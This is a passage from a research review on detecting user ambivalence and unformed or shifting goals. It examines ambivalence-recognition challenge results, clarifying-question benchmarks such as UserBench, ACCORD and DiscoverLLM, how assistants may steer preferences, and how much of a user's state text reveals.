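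Someone who says "yes, I'd love to" with a grimace may be torn, and several teams have tried to detect such mismatches. Typically, they convert the words, voice and picture into lists of numbers and subtract one list from another, hoping that a large difference indicates conflict. LIVIA's *Ambivalence/Hesitancy (AH) Video Recognition Challenge, 2nd edition* (2026), the organisers' summary, identifies two such entries, which came second and last with scores of 0.715 and 0.536.

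Kumar, Mishra and Lone (2026), in *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition*, tested whether the subtraction itself helps. They kept the rest of a system the same and changed only how it compared the channels:

| Comparison | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Subtracting one channel from another | 0.717 |
| Separating what the channels share from what they don't | 0.676 |
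| None | 0.712 |

They also retrained the second version with three different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting point and the order of its training examples. Its score ranged from 0.677 to 0.727. This spread is wider than the one in the table, so the choice of comparison made no detectable difference.

Mismatches may still be important. The annotators recorded many of them, most often between face and words. But subtracting a speech model's output from a language model's may not measure emotional disagreement, and 778 training videos may be too few for a system to learn such a measure. Results also varied so much between seeds that the experiment could have missed a gain of a point or two.

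Kumar and colleagues' complete system, which combines six models, scored 0.731 on the 525 videos. They compare this with 0.694 for what they call the strongest published system, one of the two entries based on subtraction. The uncertainty range they give for their score, 0.693 to 0.770, just includes 0.694, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Their score may also not be the highest reported, since Pereira and colleagues had already reported 0.747, apparently on the same videos.

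The paper's most useful advice is to give the models nearly equal weights and fix the confidence threshold for answering "yes" at 0.5. Many teams instead choose these settings by trying different values on the 124 validation videos. Kumar and colleagues found that this tuning lowered scores on the test videos by up to 3.4 points, almost as much as their system's whole lead over the earlier one.

### A clue in the question

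Kumar and colleagues also tell part of their system which of the seven questions the person was answering. The competition allows this, but it could make recognition much easier. People asked about a guilty pleasure are more likely to sound torn than people asked about their morning routine, so a system could do fairly well by learning which questions tend to produce a "yes".

Two results suggest that something like this happened. Kumar and colleagues ran a simple classifier on the output of a general video model and measured *average precision*, which summarises how well a system ranks the "yes" videos above the others. The classifier scored 0.650, compared with about 0.61 for random ranking, but the video component of their full system, built on the same video model, scored 0.838. The predictions of the full system's six components also correlate at 0.84 to 0.97, although one uses the picture,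 another the voice and another the words. A clue available to all of them, such as the question, would explain both results. However, Kumar and colleagues describe giving the question only to the component that combines the channels, so this explanation remains a guess.

A transcript can reveal which question the speaker was asked, even if the researchers don't supply it. For example, an answer that begins "My guilty pleasure is" identifies the question before the speaker has expressed any conflict. Some of the advantage of transcripts over facial cues may therefore come from the topic rather than from signs of ambivalence. To measure this, researchers could score a program that is given only the question, or compare systems on answers to a single question.

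### The pauses that transcription removes

The transcripts in BAH come from Whisper, a speech recogniser made by OpenAI. Like most recognisers, it omits many fillers such as "um" and "er". Kumar and colleagues found a filler in only 7% of the transcripts, although fillers were the language cue that annotators used most.

Whisper leaves the fillers out of its transcript, but it records when each chunk of speech begins and ends, so the time they took up is preserved. If someone says, "I'd like to swim more, um, er, but the pool's always packed," the transcript has "I'd like to swim more, but the pool's always packed." If the first chunk ends at 2.1 seconds and the next begins at 3.6, the fillers were in the 1.5-second gap. Kumar and colleagues calculate 16 measures from these timestamps, including the number and length of the gaps and whether one comes just before a word like "but". They call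 the result *ASR-erased time*, where ASR stands for automatic speech recognition.

| What a simple classifier received | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Transcript, processed by a language model | 0.811 |
| 11 counts of hesitant or two-sided wording | 0.800 |
| Voice, processed by a model trained on emotion | 0.764 |
| ASR-erased time | 0.718 |
| 28 measures of pauses, pitch and loudness | 0.666 |
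| Face or video | 0.636–0.669 |
| Random ranking | 0.61 |

The timestamps contain some information that the six component models lack, since predictions based on them correlate only weakly with those of the components. However, adding the timestamps to the full system did not improve its macro-F1. One difficulty is that pauses do not always indicate hesitancy. *CALM-AH* (2026) notes that they can also come from turn-taking or a fault in the recording.

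The 11 counts did almost as well as the language model. They cover features such as hedges, words like "but", negations, repeated words, and switches between positive and negative wording. A person can check the counts against the transcript, which is much harder to do with a language model's output. High counts don't prove ambivalence, though. "I think the pool might be closed, but I'm not sure" contains several of these features and expresses no mixed feelings about swimming.

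### From spoken answers to typed chat

Typed chat keeps some of the cues that BAH's annotators used and loses others:

| Cue | Automatic transcript | Typed chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for and against | Kept | Kept |
| Hedges | Kept | Kept, though some are only polite |
| Corrections and restarts | Partly removed | Mostly deleted before sending |
| "Um" and "er" | Mostly removed | Rare, and typed on purpose |
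| Pauses | Left as gaps between timestamps | Left, at best, as delays between messages |
| Tone, face and posture | Lost | Lost |

A delay between messages is even harder to interpret than a pause in speech, because the user may be ambivalent about the chatbot's suggestion or may have just stepped away.

Losing the fillers matters less than one might expect. The best transcript models scored about 0.72 on text with almost no fillers, so they must have relied mainly on wording that people can also type. In *TellTale*, Al-Tamimi and Rodan (2026) entered a text-only system, with a language model as one of its judges, in the latest competition.

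Losing the face and voice matters more when people's words sound decided. If someone tells a webcam "I'll definitely start on Monday" while looking away and shaking their head, annotators may label them as ambivalent, but the same sentence in a chat looks like a firm plan. A chatbot could not recover the missing cues by reading the text better, although it might by asking a follow-up question. Researchers who tested chatbots on BAH's transcripts would also be scoring them against labels that depend partly on cues the chatbots never receive.

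The largest difference between BAH and a chat is who asks the questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the words are so informative because participants were answering direct questions about their habits, and people who feel conflicted usually say so when asked. A user who types "How much should I exercise?" has not been asked how they feel about it, and usually writes far fewer than 65 words. BAH scores are therefore a weaker guide to how well a model could detect ambivalence in that question than to how well it could interpret the user's answer if it asked what appeals to them about exercise and what puts them off.

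## Users who have not yet formed a goal

Asking people what appeals to them and what puts them off only helps if they have an answer. Suppose three people type "Can you make me a weekly exercise plan?" and the assistant asks each of them what kind of exercise they would like. The first has a bad knee and wants to swim, but forgot to say so. Their answer improves the plan. The second feels they ought to do something but has no idea what, and answers "I don't know". The third wants to run a marathon in spring and also to keep every evening and weekend free. Their answer reveals both wishes, but the assistant still can't write a plan that satisfies both.

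The swimmer has a goal but hasn't stated it, the undecided person hasn't formed one yet, and the runner has two that are incompatible. The runner is also ambivalent about the marathon, since wanting free evenings is a reason not to train for it. Like the newly diagnosed sender, the undecided person probably needs a few sample weeks to react to. The runner needs the assistant to point out the conflict and help them decide which wish to give up.

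Researchers have mostly tested models on people like the swimmer.

### Goals the user left out

Tests of clarifying questions usually rely on a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the person. Its instructions often assume that the person has already formed a goal. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user's prompt includes the line "You know what you meant". In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the simulated user knows a list of criteria and reveals them only when the assistant asks. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), the simulated user answers from a fixed set of preferences and, if they don't cover a question, tells the assistant to use its best judgement.

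*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) lets the simulated user say "I don't know", but it assumes that a user who says this has no preference. A real person who says it might be indifferent, undecided or torn.

The same is true of larger benchmarks. *ACCORD* (2026) compares six earlier tests in which an assistant works with a user. All six include preferences the user holds but hasn't mentioned, and none includes preferences the user forms during the conversation.

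*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one of the six, is built around travel bookings. The simulated traveller begins with only the basic facts of the trip. The assistant can search for options, ask questions and recommend bookings. The traveller reveals preferences only indirectly, either when the assistant asks about them or after several turns without progress. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might say that they keep a tight schedule and like to spend little time in transit.

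For each part of the trip, such as the flight or the hotel, the assistant scores 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another option that meets every preference and 0 for anything else. In the main test it could recommend only one option for each part. In a second test it could recommend several, and only the best of them counted. The table gives the three strongest of the 11 models, with the share of the traveller's preferences that each drew out by asking:

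| Model | Score, one option | Drawn out | Score, several options | Drawn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 24% | 0.71 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 24% | 0.67 | 29% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.31 | 26% | 0.61 | 31% |

Qian and colleagues' headline result is that models' answers fit all of the user's wishes only 20% of the time. This seems to be an average over the parts of a trip. If so, the figure for complete trips would be lower.

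A good recommendation is weak evidence that a model understood the user. When GPT-4o could recommend several options, its score more than doubled, although it learned about half as much about the traveller. It scored higher because its recommendations covered more possibilities.

The models may have drawn out a low percentage of preferences partly because of the rules. Qian and colleagues count vague questions as invalid, so asking "What matters to you in a hotel?" may not reveal any preferences, although most real travellers could answer it. The models are also more than a year old.

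Qian and colleagues say that users often start a conversation before they have fully formulated their goals. But in their benchmark, UserBench, the simulated traveller's preferences are set before the conversation starts and never change. UserBench therefore tests whether a model can uncover a goal, not whether it can help someone form one.

### Hidden goals in planning tasks

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studies a different case, in which users leave out a goal because they wrongly believe the system already knows it. In the paper's example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

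The experiment used standard planning puzzles. In one, a person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand, but the robot's list of goals includes only the first. The model received this list and the plan that the person expected the robot to follow, and had to name all the person's goals. The plan was a useful clue because people rarely plan steps that serve no purpose.

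None of the four models asked a question without being told to. That is less damning than it sounds, since the prompt had asked them directly for the goals. Sikes and Sreedharan then told three of the models to ask questions, which another language model answered with the full list of goals in front of it. The table shows the share of hidden goals that two of them identified, using the same wording for the final request:

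| Puzzle | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Making sandwiches | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Delivering packages | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Exploring with rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Pointing satellites | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

Asking questions helped Gemma on every puzzle but made Qwen slightly worse on four of the five. The share of Qwen's answers that included a goal the person didn't have also rose, from 11% to 36%. The replies to Qwen's questions may explain this. Some listed every goal, which left nothing to work out, and others were wrong, as when the simulated person said the robot's list was complete when it wasn't. Both models are mid-sized, and the study is better evidence about the value of good replies than about the limits of current systems.

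### A simulated user who doesn't know yet

Kim and colleagues designed DiscoverLLM to simulate undecided users, and used it both to train models and to test them. They presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

They represent what a user could come to want as a set of trees, each starting with a broad wish and branching into more specific ones. For example, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then "includes a cat". At the start of a conversation, the user has discovered only some of the broad wishes. The user can discover a more specific wish once they have discovered the one above it.

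The simulated user can state only what they have discovered. A user who has discovered that they want a pet in the poem, but not that they want a cat, can say "maybe another type of pet?" but can't ask for a cat or answer the question "What type of pet?"

Let $I_t$ be the set of wishes the user has discovered by turn $t$. Kim and colleagues call the more specific wishes now available *refinements*. Let $E_t$ be the set of refinements that the assistant's reply $r_t$ engages, either by asking about them specifically or by including them in a draft. After the reply, the user's wishes become

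$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup E_t$$

In words, the user keeps every wish they had and adds each refinement that the reply engaged. If the reply engaged none, nothing changes.

A conversation about a poem might go like this (the remarks are invented):

| Assistant's reply | Effect on the user | What the user can say next |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what kind of animal | None | "Not sure, something nice?" |
| Writes a poem about a dog | Discovers "pet" | "I like that it's a pet. Maybe a different one?" |
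| Suggests a rabbit or a parrot | "Cat" starts to emerge | "Something more independent?" |
| Suggests a cat | Discovers "cat" | "Yes, a cat!" |

The set of discovered wishes grows from {animal} to {animal, pet} to {animal, pet, cat}. Asking "Would you like a cat?" succeeds because it names the option, whereas asking "What kind of animal?" fails.

The third row shows how near misses help. Each wish has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each related but wrong option counts 0.25 towards it. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. The dog reduces the remaining amount to 0.35. The rabbit and the parrot together count 0.5, which is enough to move "cat" from undiscovered to *emerging*, a halfway state in which the user can only hint. Another round of near misses or the suggestion of a cat could then complete the discovery.

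Kim and colleagues built the trees by working backwards from finished stories, news articles and drawings. A language model listed the features of each piece, made these features more and more general, and arranged them into trees. In a sense, every simulated user wants a particular existing piece of work but starts out unaware of most of its details.

During training, a reply earned one point for each wish it helped the user discover, minus a penalty of up to one point for length:

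$$R(r_t) = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(\lambda \cdot \max(0,\, n - \tau),\, 1\big)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the reply in tokens (words or pieces of words). With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\tau = 250$, the settings used for most of the training, a reply of 750 tokens that uncovers two wishes earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points.

### Why asking made one model worse

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared the trained models with the original models, the original models prompted to help users discover what they want, and CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to ask follow-up questions. Each conversation lasted five turns. The discovery score is the share of wishes the user had discovered by the end, excluding wishes that every model uncovered or that none did.

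| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama with prompt | 37.7% | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| CollabLLM | 37.3% | 45.8% | 43.0% |
| Llama, DiscoverLLM training | 42.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen | 35.2% | 40.7% | 47.0% |
| Qwen with prompt | 39.0% | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen, DiscoverLLM training | 45.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% |

The prompt raised Qwen's score in creative writing from 35.2% to 39.0% but lowered Llama's in drawing from 45.6% to 40.0%. According to Kim and colleagues, the two models interpreted the instruction differently. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, while Qwen offered concrete options. CollabLLM had the same problem as Llama because it was trained to ask questions.

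This explanation convincingly accounts for the scores, but the simulator's rules guarantee part of the result. Kim and colleagues designed simulated users who can't answer open questions about wishes they haven't yet discovered, so a model that asks such questions is bound to do badly. The experiment doesn't show how often real people are unable to answer them. Some people would discover what tone they want, for example, by trying to answer a question about it.

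Always offering options doesn't work either. The original Qwen nearly always produced one draft after another. After the first stage of training, it often offered several options for three replies in a row. The version that scored highest in creative writing mixed the two approaches, since a user sometimes has to see one idea worked out before discovering the next detail.

The training doesn't seem to harm users like the swimmer. Kim and colleagues also tested the trained Llama with CollabLLM's simulated user, who knows exactly what they want but hasn't said it. DiscoverLLM's final documents were closer to the intended text than those of the other models. An assistant that shows concrete options may therefore do reasonably well without working out whether users haven't stated their goal or haven't formed one yet.

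### Seventy-five real writers

Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen: the original, the prompted one or the trained one. The trained version had the highest average ratings for both the conversation and the finished text. Of its users, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the prompted version. If each version had 25 users, as these percentages suggest, only one more person gave the trained version a rating that high than gave one to the original.

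The comments are more informative. Some people felt the trained model had "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or a bit standardised. Users of the original model complained that it repeated itself and made only minor changes.

The study didn't measure how settled the participants' ideas were at the start, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the model helped people with unformed goals in particular. None of them used the prompted Llama, so the claim that people can't answer its questions is untested outside the simulation.

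### Preferences that appear along the way

*ACCORD* mixes several kinds of preference in one conversation. An assistant has to buy a product from a simulated shop or book parts of a trip, and the simulated user has preferences of four kinds. The table gives the range of average scores across five models, where 1 means that the final choice satisfied every preference of that kind:

| Preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
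|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | A shoe size the user forgot to mention | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Unstated and flexible | A feature the user would like but can do without | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | A colour that is out of stock | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | A feature the user wants only after hearing about it | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

Triggered preferences are the closest to unformed goals. Someone shopping for running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates, and may realise they want them only when the assistant mentions a shoe that has them. Asking what features they want would not reveal this preference.

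*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for all models in both settings. That is clearly true of shopping, but in travel three of the five models did slightly better on triggered preferences than on unachievable ones. The scores for flexible preferences are slightly inflated, because a choice that fails to meet one still earns partial credit.

The very low shopping scores come from about 35 triggered preferences across 100 scenarios, and some of these preferences are odd. In one scenario, a customer looking for protein powder wants a pack of exactly 19 servings, but reveals this only if the assistant mentions that size. Failing to uncover such a preference is weak evidence that an assistant can't help someone work out what they want from exercise.

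A second prompt made the models state, before each step, whether they were still uncertain about the user's preferences. It hardly changed the results of the stronger models. Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, asked so many questions in the travel test that it completed only 22.5% of the tasks, down from 95.7%. Like the prompted Llama in Kim and colleagues' study, it responded to uncertainty by asking more questions, whether or not they were useful.

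### Goals that users drop, and goals that clash

DiscoverLLM's update rule adds refinements to the user's wishes but cannot remove any. Kim and colleagues checked the assumption that wishes only accumulate against their 75 real conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. This result is reassuring for short writing tasks, but less so for exercise or smoking, where people go back and forth for months.

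Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested models on goals that do change. Their simulated users can add a goal, delete one, or replace a goal $g$ with another, $g'$:

$$G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

Eight recent models completed 58–64% of 125 tasks perfectly when they received the final goals directly, but 18–26% when they had to work out the same goals from a conversation in which the user often changed their mind. In a separate comparison, changes of mind lowered scores more than the length of the conversation did. The average score was 0.78 for a direct request, 0.73 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.47 for an equally long one with changes.

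When the researchers gave one model the correct final list of the user's goals alongside the conversation, its average score rose from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 for a direct request. The abandoned goals apparently still influenced its answers.

These users change their minds, but they always know exactly what they want, and their final goal is set before the conversation begins. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses the same design because a fixed final goal lets a computer check the answer.

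People like the marathon runner are harder to represent. DiscoverLLM would treat "ready for a marathon" and "every evening and weekend free" as two wishes and give an assistant a point for uncovering each, even though no plan could satisfy both. The runner hasn't decided what to give up, whereas *ACCORD*'s users with unachievable preferences have already settled on a fallback, such as paying $200 for business class if $150 isn't possible.

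The nearest evidence comes from research on conflicting instructions. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models, particularly commercial ones, were good at detecting conflicts between a user's instructions when asked to look for them. When they were only asked to respond, they mostly didn't mention the conflict. If that carries over to personal goals, a model might confidently give the runner a training plan that takes up their Sundays, without mentioning the conflict.

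A user's statements can also conflict over time. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) includes users whose exercise habits, spending discipline or commitment to their career oscillate. An assistant with memory should treat the latest statement as a correction of earlier ones when a user has replaced one goal with another, but not when the user keeps going back and forth.

### Nobody asks which user it is

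None of these studies directly tests whether a model can tell an unstated goal from an unformed or conflicting one. The users all have settled preferences in UserBench and undiscovered ones in DiscoverLLM. ACCORD includes both kinds of user but scores the final purchase or booking, which may satisfy a preference by luck. A direct test could have users with each of these three kinds of goal send the same opening message and the same first reply, "I'm not sure", and then check whether the assistant learns enough from the rest of the conversation to treat them differently.

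There is a hint from real conversations that models may mistake the lack of a goal for an unfinished task. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of chat logs, used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether users had completed their tasks. The model's labels agreed poorly with those of two human annotators, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.12. Many of the conversations it labelled "incomplete" had no concrete task. In one, the user had only said "Hi".

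Simulated users also make the problem look simpler than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate could vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Kim and colleagues repeated their test with two other models playing the user, and DiscoverLLM kept its lead. But every version of the simulated user followed the same theory of how people discover what they want, so these tests can't show whether the theory is right.

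### Helping to form a goal and shaping it

An assistant that helps someone form a goal also influences which goal they form. If the undecided person sees three sample weeks of swimming, cycling and yoga, they will probably not end up wanting to join a hiking club.

How much this matters depends on whether people discover preferences or construct them. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences on the spot, influenced by the options in front of them. *DimSteer* (2026) takes this as a reason to show writers possible changes of style, because they may recognise a preference they couldn't have named. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw a more cautious conclusion from the same research. They argue that if asking about a preference can change it, designers should consider how a system influences what people come to want, as well as whether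 it satisfies their preferences.

DiscoverLLM can't measure this influence. Its simulated users discover only wishes that are already in their trees, so an assistant that keeps offering dogs will never make a cat person want a dog. A real person might settle for the dog and later say they had wanted one all along. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people with no initial direction would give the assistant more influence. Their reward would not discourage an assistant from using that influence, because it counts the wishes a user acquires whether or not the user would have acquired them without the assistant.

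Two experiments with people suggest that the worry is realistic. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults give advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The rest first read a fixed text written by AI. Those who talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who read the text, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the chatbot.

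The shift had largely disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI, so one short conversation is unlikely to have a lasting effect on people's values. But the shift could still matter for someone who makes a decision during the conversation, such as signing up for a year at a gym.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that an assistant's clarifying questions can make people less critical of its responses. They had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences that the task had left open, each with two possible answers. This half spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 60% of responses unchanged, compared with 46%.

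Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the responses took the users' answers into account. But these users also accepted more of the responses that broke a stated requirement, 52% against 39%. They were especially likely to accept a faulty response when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

Those participants had a written list of requirements to check the response against. Someone who has not yet formed a goal has no such list, and may judge a plan mainly by whether it seems to fit what they have just told the assistant.

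A single default plan also steers people, probably more strongly than a set of options does, so refusing to offer options would not avoid the problem. Researchers could instead measure the steering by showing similar users different sets of options at random and checking whether their final goals differ. If users mostly end up wanting whichever activity they saw first, such as swimming or cycling, the assistant has a large influence on their goals. Asking users to explain their choices would be a weaker check, because people do not always know their own reasons.

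The choice of options matters even more if the user is ambivalent about exercising at all. Three sample weeks of exercise may help someone who wants to exercise but does not know what to do. If an assistant mistakes ambivalence for an unformed goal and offers the same options, the user could end up choosing a plan before deciding whether they want to exercise.

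## How much of a user's state can be read from text

An assistant can recognise that a user is ambivalent only if something in the conversation shows it. Most tests of recognition count an answer as wrong when it differs from a label, without checking whether the text contained enough information to get it right. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model overlooked evidence or that the text didn't contain enough of it.

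### The argument from missing evidence

Chin's explanation for why chatbots miss the early stages of change, that people's queries barely differ in meaning between stages, is one version of a more general argument:

1. A reader who has only a message must infer the sender's state from its words and from what is generally true of people who write such words.
2. People in different motivational states often send the same words.
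3. When they do, no reader can do better than name the state that is most common among the senders.
4. A model's error on such a message is therefore no sign of a weakness in the model.

The third step sets an upper limit on accuracy. Let $P(m)$ be the share of all messages that read $m$, and $P(s \mid m)$ the share of the people sending $m$ who are in state $s$. The best possible reader then has an accuracy of

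$$A_{\max} = \sum_m P(m)\, \max_s P(s \mid m)$$

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot "How much should I exercise?", of whom 40 are ready to start, 35 are torn and 25 are resistant. Because their messages are identical, even a perfect reader can do no better than answer "ready" every time, which is right for 40% of them.

The first and third steps are hard to dispute. The second is true of bare questions, but how often it holds for longer messages has to be measured. The conclusion is a reason to excuse a model's wrong guess, but not its overconfidence. A model that treats all 100 people as ready to start doesn't account for the 60% chance that it is wrong about any one of them.

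Missing evidence can't explain all of a model's errors on a set of messages if another reader does better on the same text. Human readers are the most important comparison, but comparing a different prompt can be enough. In Luo and colleagues' test on acted counselling sessions, a long prompt did much better than CAMI with a similarly small model, so missing evidence can't explain all of CAMI's errors. If people do no better than a model, though, the evidence may be missing, or both may be overlooking it.

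### Private thoughts behind real messages

To measure how much users leave out, researchers need to know what the users were thinking. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected these thoughts from 1,058 people recruited online. Each person chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 language models. They could record why they had sent a message and how they had taken a reply, and the model never saw these thoughts. The dataset has 2,155 conversations, with 17,058 messages and 10,174 recorded thoughts.

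In one conversation, someone flying to Brazil for a conference asks what to prepare. They ask because they have little experience of travelling abroad and worry about forgetting something important, but their message doesn't express this worry.

GPT-5.4 rated how much of each thought the user's messages expressed, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (all of it). For reactions, it looked at the message the user sent next. Three models then tried to infer the thoughts from the conversation, and a different model rated each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to what the user had written:

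| | Reasons for a message | Reactions to a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the user's message | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| Inferred by GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Inferred by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Inferred by Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average of the three models | 2.93 | 2.54 |

Jin and colleagues attribute the low scores to missing evidence, since several reasons or reactions could fit the same conversation. That is plausible, but they ran no human baseline, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the text and how much from the models. Simpler baselines would also have helped. About 72% of the reactions were plainly positive, so a program that always guessed "I'm happy with this reply" would usually get the general attitude right. Repeating the user's own message might have matched the reasons about as well as the models' guesses did, although the two rating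 scales differ slightly.

Another part of the study gives better evidence that users leave things out. In the same 1,985 conversations, the researchers found 1,000 usable cases of dissatisfaction in users' private reactions but only 450 in their next messages. The comparison isn't exact, because dissatisfied users who leave don't send another message, but a chatbot would have nothing to read in those cases either.

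### Two failures, and possibly two causes

One user asked for a three-day training plan. The reply also covered nutrition, supplements, cardio and "final success tips". The user privately wrote, "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition." They then asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories a day. Gemini guessed that the user was satisfied with the plan, and the guess scored 1 out of 5. Probably no reader could have done better, because asking for a diet looks like interest in the nutrition advice.

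Another user asked how to start a motorcycle as a learner, then what the switches do, and then "Is it a must for a riders licence". Their private reason for asking was to stay safe and avoid being arrested. GPT-5.4 took "it" to mean the switches, and guessed that the user wanted to know whether the licence test covers them. This guess also scored 1. But a careful reader might well have understood that the user was asking whether a learner needs a licence to ride. If most readers would have, the text contained enough information and the model failed to use it.

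The scoring can be harsh, too. A student struggling to manage their time added that people at home kept interrupting them to ask for favours. Claude guessed that the student wanted advice on handling the interruptions. The student wrote in their own note that they felt close to a solution and had remembered another big problem. A model judge gave the guess 1 out of 5, although both the guess and the note concern an obstacle to the student's schedule.

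### What the thoughts add, and what they leave out

Jin and colleagues also had the three models predict each user's next message, with and without the private thoughts. With the thoughts, the average similarity to the real message rose from 21.6 to 30.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude gained most (21.3 to 35.5), while GPT-5.4 and Gemini gained 6 to 7 points. The thoughts contain information that the models did not, and perhaps could not, get from the conversation alone.

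The size of the gain is less certain. The test used only thoughts that a model had rated as informative. Participants could also write down their thoughts at any time, so some may have described their reaction to a reply after deciding what to ask next. Even with the thoughts, the predictions were poor, on a scale where 25 means minimal overlap and 50 means a partial match.

For ambivalence, the main limitation is that a user's reason for sending a message does not show their motivational state. "I want to lose weight" explains why someone asked for a training plan, but they could be eager to start or dreading it. Jin and colleagues sort these reasons into seven types, such as giving context or continuing a task, but none covers mixed feelings.

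Asking people to write down their thoughts may also hide ambivalence. Jin and colleagues warn that participants may adopt clearer intentions or more extreme preferences because these are easier to put into words. A person who half wants to exercise might write "to get fit" and leave out their reluctance.

### How well people read the same text

Psychologists use the term *empathic accuracy* for how correctly someone infers another person's thoughts and feelings. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) recorded interviews with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Each man then watched his recording and wrote down what he remembered thinking at particular moments. 326 American students watched clips of the interviews and guessed these thoughts, scoring an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

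Much of what the men reported thinking was missing from what they said, which scored only 0.73 out of 3 for how closely it matched their thoughts. Students whose guesses stayed closer to the men's words were more accurate. Hodges and Kezer also describe an earlier experiment in which people who read only a transcript did worse than people who heard the recording, but better than people who watched it without intelligible sound. ThoughtTrace lacks a human baseline, and the students' results are a poor substitute for one, because thoughts during an interview can wander further from the conversation than a reason for sending a message.

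Two newer studies compare people with models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts:

| Readers | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of the same age group, gender and race as the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
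| People who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models found more of the writers' emotions than the human readers did, without a higher share of false guesses. The posts must therefore have contained evidence that the human readers missed, so human performance is not an upper limit on what can be read from text. Some of the gap may come from scoring by majority vote, because people choosing from 28 labels often pick different ones, leaving no label with a majority. All the readers struggled when a post had few emotional cues. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, though it contained little more than the bird's name.

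*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 conversations between 11 people and chatbots, with the people recording their emotions and preferences turn by turn. Eleven models tried to predict these records, and in a small pilot three people did the same for seven of the conversations. When predicting which of two replies the user preferred, the three people were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, while the models averaged 54% on the same conversations. On yes/no questions about how the user would have liked the chatbot to behave, the people were right about 79% of the time and the models about 80%.

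Human readers did much worse at identifying what the user had wanted from the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. Their answers overlapped with the user's by 0.07 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best model reached 0.71 on the full set. Lubrano and colleagues suspect the readers may have ticked too few goals. Seven conversations are too few to settle anything, but the best reader's 72% suggests that most models were overlooking some evidence of what users preferred.

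None of these studies asked readers to identify ambivalence, and skill at one kind of inference may not carry over to another. *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* (Flykt, Dewari and colleagues, 2023) found that people who were good at recognising emotional expressions were barely better than others at inferring unspoken thoughts and feelings.

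### Self-reports, observers' labels and behaviour

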